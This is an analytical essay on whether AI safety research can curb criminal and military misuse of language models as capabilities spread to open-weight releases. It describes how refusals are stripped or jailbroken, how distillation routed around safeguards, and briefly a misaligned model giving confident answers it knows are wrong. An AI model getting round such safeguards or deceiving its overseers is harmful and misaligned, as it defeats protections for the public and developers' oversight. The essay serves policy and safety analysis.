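# Can AI safety research reduce military and criminal misuse of language models once their capabilities spread?

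## The argument that safety research cannot stop misuse

Some critics argue that AI safety research cannot stop people from deliberately using language models to cause harm, because dangerous abilities will spread to everyone who wants them and the protections researchers build will not spread with them. A model that writes software can also write malware, and a model that summarises research can also help someone plan an attack. Companies, universities and governments try to reduce such misuse as one part of their safety research.

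The war with Iran in early 2026 prompted two short statements of this view. One is David Stephen's article for Irish Tech News, *What is the impact of Iran War on AI Safety, Alignment?* Stephen argues that Iran's missiles let a much weaker state hurt a superpower, and he expects AI to reduce the gap between countries in a similar way. He writes that the data, designs and software libraries for building a model are public, and that a team with enough resources can get the processors one way or another. Some government or company can therefore build a private model that does what public chatbots refuse to do, with no regulation and no outcry. He adds that no known design prevents a developer from training an unsafe model. Most safety measures are added after the main training, so a developer who does not want them can leave them out. Stephen concludes that safety work is mostly good business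 for companies with a public to please, and "maybe futile" otherwise. He suggests possible exceptions, such as models that stop working unless they connect to the internet for vetting, but gives no evidence that these would work.

Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* that nobody should rely on companies to design ethical systems, because governments "can simply seize the property of conscientious objectors". He was writing just after the Trump administration had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He says little more about government compulsion. Most of the essay is about how language models make war easy to think about by turning violence into smooth abstractions.

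### Weights, training and release

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the model predicts badly. This stage takes weeks or months on large clusters of specialised chips and gives the model its general abilities.

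A second, much cheaper stage, called fine-tuning, shapes how the model behaves. Developers use it to train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. People or another model compare possible answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. This generally does not delete the knowledge behind a refused answer. The same weights hold both the knowledge and the tendency to withhold it, and anyone who has the weights can train them again.

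How the developer releases a model determines who holds its weights. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a licensed provider controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can check who the users are, run classifiers (separate systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful), close accounts, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them.

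Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in how people judge them. The framework is still fairly blunt about the safeguards that open release removes. Identity checks, input and output filters, and oversight of where the model runs all depend on the developer controlling the connection between user and model. Once the weights are public, only the safety training still applies, and users can often train that away.

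### Misuse and misalignment

Safety researchers also work on misalignment, which is a different problem from misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the two by who has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who wants help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly acts against its developer's intent. For example, it might give confident answers that pass human checks even though it has information that they are wrong. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

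Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's wishes, which suits criminal use better than military use. A defence ministry that trains its own targeting model is the developer, so by this definition it could not misuse the model. Defining misuse simply as the deliberate use of a model to cause harm avoids this problem, but does not settle which military uses count, since people disagree about when harm done in war is wrongful.

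Progress on alignment may make misuse worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that an aligned system does what somebody wants, and that person may be malicious. A system that nobody can steer is not much use to a criminal. Training on human feedback typically aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to an attacker. Harmlessness counteracts this, but users have repeatedly found ways around it.

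Their argument concerns hypothetical systems that surpass humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. They call it speculative but think a milder version may hold for present models. They also deny that the tradeoff is inevitable. They see no obvious way that research on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under hostile inputs, would increase misuse, and they think the same of most governance measures. If they are right, "safety research" is too broad a category for the critics' argument, because some of it could reduce misuse while some makes misuse easier, which is a more serious problem than failing to prevent it.

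### The five premises

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum essay from February 2026, gives the fullest account of which safeguards fail when a model is openly released. It considers which of the defences against AI risks proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would work on an open-weight model. Users can remove trained-in guardrails and switch off any classifier that runs on their own hardware. No company can turn a bad actor away, because downloads are anonymous and bad actors "have access by default". The essay does not treat safety work as pointless, however. It describes open models as a public good and calls for people to look for alternatives to regulation while there is time.

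None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Put together, their points suggest something like this:

1. Dangerous capabilities will reach anyone who wants them.
2. Safeguards will not go with them.
3. People whom one model blocks will use another.
4. States can compel developers to cooperate, or can build models of their own.
5. Safety research consists of safeguards on models.

The conclusion is that safety research does not reduce misuse.

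The argument about criminal misuse depends on the claims that capabilities spread, that safeguards can be removed, and that users switch models. If unguarded models are available, and everyone refused by a guarded model moves to one, then the guarded model's refusals prevent no misuse. For state misuse, the premise that governments can compel developers or build their own models may be enough by itself, because a government with that power need not wait for capabilities to spread. The fifth premise extends the conclusion from safeguards to safety research in general. Without it, the argument shows at most that safeguards fail.

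The first premise also depends heavily on who counts as "anyone". Stephen's own version covers teams with the resources to train a model, which leaves out most criminals. Tse and colleagues likewise expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes serious computing power and expertise. But they add that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without having to modify anything. So the first premise may be close to true of access to an altered frontier model, even if most people can't alter one themselves.

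### What it means to reduce misuse

Safety research reduces misuse if there would have been more misuse without it, even if misuse still rises every year. Overlooking this makes it easy to overrate the argument that safety research cannot stop misuse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to use a hosted model for fraud and its safeguards block 600 of them. If 540 of those 600 succeed with another model, the safeguards prevent 60 frauds. The share of attempts prevented is *b* × (1 − *s*), where *b* is the share that the safeguards block and *s* is the share of blocked people who succeed elsewhere. In this example, that is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. The result is zero only if the safeguards block nobody or everyone they block succeeds elsewhere.

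Delay also reduces harm. If criminals would cause harm *h* per month with a capability, keeping it from them for *d* months prevents harm of *h* × *d*, even if they later misuse it as much as they would have without the delay. The benefit is larger if defenders use those months to fix the weaknesses that criminals would have exploited.

The strong version of the argument, that safety research does not reduce misuse at all, therefore holds only if switching is complete and delay is worth nothing. That seems very hard to defend. A critic could instead argue that the reduction is too small to justify its cost. This is a serious position, but it needs measurements, which the five premises do not supply. A full account would also subtract any misuse that the research itself makes easier, which the calculations above leave out.

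Researchers make the same kind of comparison when they assess the marginal risk of releasing a model, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an open-weight model only copies abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere, its release adds little risk. Tse and colleagues accept this test but warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one across many releases. Something similar seems to apply when misusers can switch between models. Each developer's safeguards change little as long as a rival offers an unguarded model, but safeguards on all the leading models together might still have a larger effect.

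### The moderate version

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case two years before the Iran war, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on context that the model lacks. A phishing email, for example, might be an ordinary message telling its target that a project deadline is close and that the details are in the attachment. The attachment is malicious, but the attacker never shows it to the model, so a developer could prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails. They add that most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, and that a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards.

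This argument would apply even to a hosted model whose refusals never failed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie primarily outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose changing the purpose of red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Since any model can be misused, they argue, testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, instead of whether misuse is possible, so that defenders have early warning.

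They also say that aligning models is not useless. Some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful in any context, and they think it important that models refuse to produce it. They see an advantage in hosted models, because an investigator who can read hundreds of requests from one account knows far more about its owner's purpose than a filter that judges each request separately. The prospect of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or in its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions seem to differ little.

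The phishing example is somewhat dated because it assumes a model that writes one email and has no other context. An AI agent that collects personal details from social media, writes the email, takes over the account and copies out the files has most of the missing context, so a developer could train it to refuse that job without making it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor mention such a chain of steps as a capability that testers should watch for. An attacker can still divide the work into innocent-looking pieces and give each to a separate session, so their argument still holds, but it is weaker for attackers who want the model to do everything.

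### Whether safety research is only safeguards on models

The fifth premise is the easiest to check, because researchers publish lists of what they work on. For misuse, Shah and colleagues list refusal training, monitoring, restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, and security against the theft of weights. All of these try to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, and the first three premises bear on all of them. But the list also includes societal readiness, which means using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by rapidly patching vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The stated aim is to keep bad actors from causing severe harm even when they have access to dangerous capabilities. This work already assumes that capabilities will spread, so their spread is not an objection to it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a set of policy recommendations on open-weight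 models, likewise says that nobody can contain a model after its release, but that investment in technical safeguards and societal preparedness is still worthwhile.

A more ambitious argument is that capabilities can spread without misuse following. The February 2026 forum essay quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He expects that by the time an open-weight model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, governments would have vastly more capable systems, which would probably find the terrorists and stop them. The essay's author replies that this would require something close to worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no country could impose alone. For the next few years, the essay's author has the stronger argument, because Kokotajlo's defence relies on systems that do not yet exist and the risk may well arrive before them.

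A supporter of the original argument could reply that patching software is ordinary security work, not safety research. That definition would preserve the fifth premise, but the argument would then support only the much narrower conclusion that refusals, filters and access rules do not reduce misuse. Counting patching as safety research would not answer every part of the argument either. Patching makes infrastructure harder for both criminals and foreign state hackers to attack, but it does nothing about a government that uses a model to choose bombing targets.

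## How fast dangerous capabilities spread

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that could build a working software attack with little human help, and gave access only to selected partners. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that did almost as well on some of the same tests. For this capability, the critics' first premise came close to true in under five months. Whether the spread can be stopped is a harder question that depends on how it happens and what sets its pace.

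### The routes

Dangerous capabilities spread most directly when a company openly releases a strong model. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its appearance in an open-weight one, and it depends partly on what companies choose to release. A company could publish its best model the day it finishes training.

Capabilities also spread when someone steals a model's weights. The thief gets the model at full strength without paying to train it. A criminal might sell or publish the weights, while a state would presumably keep them secret, so outsiders might never learn of the theft. The best-known public case is a leak from 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

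Another developer can also build the capability independently, and may do so without trying, since skill at hacking seems to come partly from skill at programming. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability was "emergent" and developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training, the stage after the main training run.

Distillation is a faster way to gain similar capabilities. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of doing it covertly to Claude through networks of fake accounts. The account is detailed but one-sided, and Anthropic competes with these companies. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between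 May and July 2026, and more than 3.4 million to Z.ai over 17 days in June and July. It also claims that Z.ai rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to collect the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 for training its own models.

Anthropic also describes a campaign to develop hacking skills in the run-up to GLM-5.3, which is hard to reconcile with the word "emergent". Z.ai's researchers built hacking puzzles from public data on software flaws. They tried to solve them with Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because its cyber safeguards degraded the results. They then used another US company's leading model to produce the solutions and the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them, choosing these models expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

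If this account is right, Fable's safeguards kept Z.ai from copying Fable, but Z.ai got what it needed from other models. Keeping the best model private did not stop Z.ai either. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which the general public can use, so GLM-5.3 apparently got close to Mythos Preview without copying from it. It is unclear how much copying from other models contributed. Z.ai could perhaps have reached the same level on its own a few months later, in which case tighter safeguards at every US company would have delayed it by only those months.

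### Falling costs

Computing gets cheaper for everyone at once, because chips do more work per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that each actor gets a more capable model for the same money, so the biggest spenders tend to keep reaching new capabilities first.

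Suppose, hypothetically, that a model able to write exploits costs $200 million to train today, and that this cost halves every year. In three years, a company with $25 million could train one, while a company spending $200 million could train a model that would cost $1.6 billion today.

In expecting AI to narrow the gap between strong and weak countries, Stephen considers the access effect but not the performance effect. Both effects seem to occur. Weaker actors do get the capabilities the leaders had, but by then the leaders have better ones. The leaders' advantage is less reassuring for crime than for competition between states, because a criminal needs only a model good enough to get past the target's defences.

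### Measuring the lag

To measure how far an open-weight model lags, testers find the earliest hosted model that did about as well on the same tests and count the months between the two releases. The measured lag depends a good deal on the tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one general index, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

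AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the more recent lag at 4 to 7 months. The range comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest are meant for people with some technical background but little security experience, and a handful require ten or more years in the field. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

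The second test is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, before stalling around step 11. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and because a model may stall from trouble with long plans rather than a lack of hacking skill. The simulated network also has no defenders who might notice the intruder.

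The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got a similar figure by another method. It combines several benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from exam scoring that estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability together. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves it half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability and with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, in overall ability.

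| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable hosted model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal cyber tests | Leading models of the time | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
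| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined cyber score | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

These figures are more trustworthy than the claims made when a model is released. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as about as good at long tasks as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which would have meant almost no lag. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished software test. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, sometimes unintentionally, but a private test is harder to prepare for.

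AISI may have slightly overestimated the lag, because it did not look for special prompts or tools that would have improved the open-weight models' results. It also cautioned that a lag measured up to February 2026 could not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that came in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

For a while it looked as if they might not. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the newest US models. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best US models did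 so for about 20 flaws on average.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai closed most of that gap within weeks. Sources differ on which event they count as the release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag is therefore just over four months to the announcement and nearly five to the weights. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it, so its head start was longer.

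Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. They used ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 Chrome flaws on which Kimi K3 had done poorly. A model receives a vulnerable version of the program and the patch for the flaw, and tries to turn the flaw into a working exploit. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

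That is 12% for GLM-5.3 against 14% for Mythos Preview. By a rough calculation, two equally able models would differ by at least this much about half the time, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview is better. It does not show that the models are equal either, since a test with a sample this small could easily miss a real difference of five or six percentage points. On a second test, which Anthropic built itself, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, against 6 for Mythos Preview. These counts are small, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never took full control, which suggests that something changed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

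Z.ai claims the same jump in its model card, where GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no product to sell, also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable at developing exploits, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Exploit development is worth tracking, but it is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, identifies it as an area where Mythos Preview made a major advance. Finding a flaw is a separate skill, and an intruder also has to move through a network and carry out a long plan. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, evaluated GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight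 model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It judged the model the most capable open-weight one for cyber tasks so far, but well behind current US models, by around four months. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures, which also show a gap: GLM-5.3 scores 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scores 78.0%. These percentages are higher than Anthropic's because the benchmark can also give credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading its memory.

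Open-weight models can be both "well behind" and "four months behind", because the gap in ability depends on the lag and on how fast the leaders are improving. If the leaders gain one point a month, a lag of eight months leaves open-weight models eight points behind. If the leaders speed up to three points a month, a lag of only four months leaves them twelve points behind, so the gap grows even though the lag shrinks. For misuse, however, the lag seems the more useful number, because it gives a rough estimate of when a known dangerous capability will become available without the developer's controls. The existence of a better model doesn't protect a bank with unpatched software from that capability.

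### How much depends on developers

Restricting a hosted model does little about models that other companies make. In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Days later, on 16 June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone in any country. But GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, an older model than Mythos 5. Two months later, even GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos 5. Such an order can withhold the newest capabilities until a rival publishes a model that has them, which at present seems to take months.

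Z.ai presented the publication of GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos, as Baptista and Chen reported, and argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai also had a product to promote, since it launched a service for scanning code with GLM-5.3 at the same time, according to the Wired article *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The article describes the model as a sign of how quickly open-weight models are gaining superhuman hacking skills.

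The lag between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 reflects how quickly one company, Z.ai, gained these capabilities at least as much as how quickly they spread. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that two other recent open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0% in the same Anthropic comparison. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 on its own servers, the lag would have lasted until someone else published a comparable model, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

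The lag for any capability is the time between its first appearance in a hosted model and the first developer publishing a model that has it. Persuading that developer to hold back gains only the time until the next one publishes. That could be many months if a single company is far ahead of the other publishers, but it could be a few weeks if five are close together, in which case only an agreement among all of them would make much difference. This supports the critics more than it supports anyone who hopes that a single responsible company can contain a capability, though it also means that developers' decisions can change the pace.

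### How much depends on compute

Some people expect a shortage of computing power to hold Chinese developers back. Pukar Hamal, head of the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. The US restricts exports of these chips to China.

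GLM-5.3 seems to weaken this argument, though it does not refute it. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its exploit scores in about two months without repeating the most expensive part of training. Post-training also needs chips, and Z.ai may have saved some of the work by copying answers from US models. But if dangerous skills can come from extra training on an existing base model, limits on chips will delay those skills less than they delay the next base model. Hamal may still be right about who stays ahead. The leading US models have been ahead in every measurement so far, as the performance effect predicts when US companies have the most computing power.

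Compute also limits who can use a model after its release. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion parameters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at a precision of one byte per parameter, and at that precision GLM-5.3's weights alone would need about 700 gigabytes of memory. No ordinary home computer has that much, so the typical criminal would have to rent machines or pay a company that hosts the model.

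Renting is cheap, however. At advertised prices, a full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models got less far. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this cost $20.40 and took the model eight hours and a researcher 20 minutes. The researcher was presumably an expert, and a beginner might have needed much longer or failed.

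Small models are improving too. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a blog post that disputes a White House memo on the limits of distillation, includes tests of an Alibaba Qwen model that can run on a laptop when compressed. The model regularly beat Opus 4.6 in some hacking scenarios, while small Qwen models of the previous generation could not complete the evaluation. The author does not consider the model a general replacement for Opus. But someone who runs it on their own laptop needs no hosting company, so no provider could notice what they are doing.

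### Unstoppable or delayed

In a post quoted by TraeAI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. The evidence so far fits that prediction. Each time leading hosted models have gained hacking skills since 2025, open-weight models have reached a similar level within a year, most recently within five months. Neither restricted access to Mythos Preview nor export controls on chips prevented this.

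The measurements show a lag, but nobody has shown that it must stay this short. The fall from 6 to 10 months to 4 to 7 months is based on a handful of models, and a single release can change the figure by months in either direction. AISI is unsure whether the lag will keep shrinking. Z.ai or its rivals could withhold the weights of their next models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or their government could require them to. That looks less likely while open release brings them customers and prestige, so it seems wiser to plan for a lag of about four months than to hope for a longer one.

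The first premise also covers dangerous capabilities in general, but almost all of this evidence concerns hacking. Hacking skills may well spread unusually fast, because a developer can generate endless practice problems on a computer and check the answers automatically, and training a model to write software already teaches it part of the skill. Help with biological weapons is harder to practise or check in this way, because the real test takes place in a laboratory. AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other capabilities, and the claim that dangerous biological skills will reach everyone within months remains an extrapolation.

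## Whether safeguards survive the release of a model's weights

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing the weights to finish security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported that it also promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. The critics' second premise is that protections like these do not last once anyone can download a model. This is almost true by definition for the access programme, since Z.ai can check who uses its own servers but not who runs a downloaded copy. The strengthened refusals are in the weights, so how long they last depends on how hard they are to remove.

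### Safeguards that need a server

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, sort safeguards by how much control the developer needs over where the model runs. Classifiers and access rules depend on this control, but a developer who limits what a model learns, or trains it to refuse, needs none afterwards.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After the weights are public |
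|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | Server | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Monitoring of accounts | Server | No effect on downloaded copies |
| Classifiers | Server | Users can switch off any copy that comes with the model |
| Withdrawal or correction | Server | Existing copies stay in use |
| Refusal training | Weights | Works until someone removes it |
| Missing knowledge | Weights | Works until someone supplies the knowledge |
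| Resistance to retraining | Weights | Raises the cost of altering the model |

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), publishing a classifier with an open-weight model is still useful. An honest company can run it to protect its own customers.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose the chance to correct their mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published four months later. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

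Some researchers hope a developer can keep some control over a released model by publishing most of the weights and running the rest on its own server, so that the model does not work without a connection. This resembles Stephen's suggestion of models that stop working unless they go online for vetting. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and that nobody understands well how the difficulty grows as the developer hides more. Constant communication with the server also slows the model down. A developer could instead publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.3 has. For now, these ideas look more useful as a trial stage before full release, when the developer can still decide against it.

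### What it costs to remove refusals

Refusal training stays in the weights, but people can remove it quickly. The Financial Times tried this in May 2026 with Alice, an AI safety firm that presumably gains when companies worry about the problem. According to its article, syndicated in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The tool's creator says that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that he altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

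The altered Llama model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. The test did not show whether the answers were correct, or better than what a search engine would find. Google did not dispute the result and called the technique a known challenge for all open models.

Altering GLM-5.3 cost more, about $4,400 according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, presumably in part because its base model is ten times the size of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. A state or an organised criminal group could easily afford that, though a lone fraudster might find it expensive. But only one person has to pay. If that person publishes the altered model and a hundred others use it, the cost works out at about $44 per user.

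Many attackers would not need an altered model. In the same work, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100% of cases, but never past those of safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic chose the tricks and was comparing a competitor's product with its own. The test is also weak evidence of how Claude would hold up against skilled attackers, who would try more sophisticated methods. But CAISI had already found weaknesses in GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US models it used for comparison. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, so GLM-5.2 was probably not an unusually careless release.

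Reports in August 2026 that researchers had managed to alter every open-weight model they tried come from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. The researchers scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. Because an altered model would be less worrying if the alteration ruined it, they counted an alteration only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached at least 0.74 under that limit, and the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

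Without the limit, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18% while its harmfulness score rose, and a model in that state would be little use to a criminal. All 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues also tried two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, and found them no harder to alter. These results don't suggest that larger models will resist alteration by themselves, but a score for convincing answers doesn't measure how much real harm the answers would enable.

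### Why the problem grows with the model

Larger models also gain more dangerous capability when someone removes their safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as *c* × *a*, where *c* is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers and *a* is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but mostly harmless science. The safety gap is the increase in this product when the safeguards are removed.

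Suppose, with invented numbers, that stripping raises *c* from 0.1 to 0.9. A small model with an accuracy of 0.35 rises from about 0.04 to 0.32, a gap of 0.28. A large model with an accuracy of 0.8 rises from 0.08 to 0.72, a gap of 0.64. Both models look fairly safe before stripping, and a developer who tests only the released versions would see little difference between them.

This pattern appeared in Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion, and the gap widened as the models grew. The measure is crude, because guessing among four answers gives an accuracy of 0.25, so even a model that knows nothing can show a gap. It also uses quiz questions as a proxy for practical help. Still, it seems right that refusals hide more capability as models improve, so removing them does more damage.

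### Training a model to resist retraining

Several research groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One approach simulates an attacker during training. The developer repeatedly retrains the model towards harmful answers, sees how its behaviour changes, and adjusts the original weights so the same retraining would have less effect. Another approach, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing when it receives a harmful request, so it can't produce a coherent answer even if it starts one.

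Researchers usually measure resistance in training steps, in each of which the attacker shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. The inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred. Inventors tend to test a defence against the attacks it was designed for, while a real attacker can try any attack and keep changing the settings until something works.

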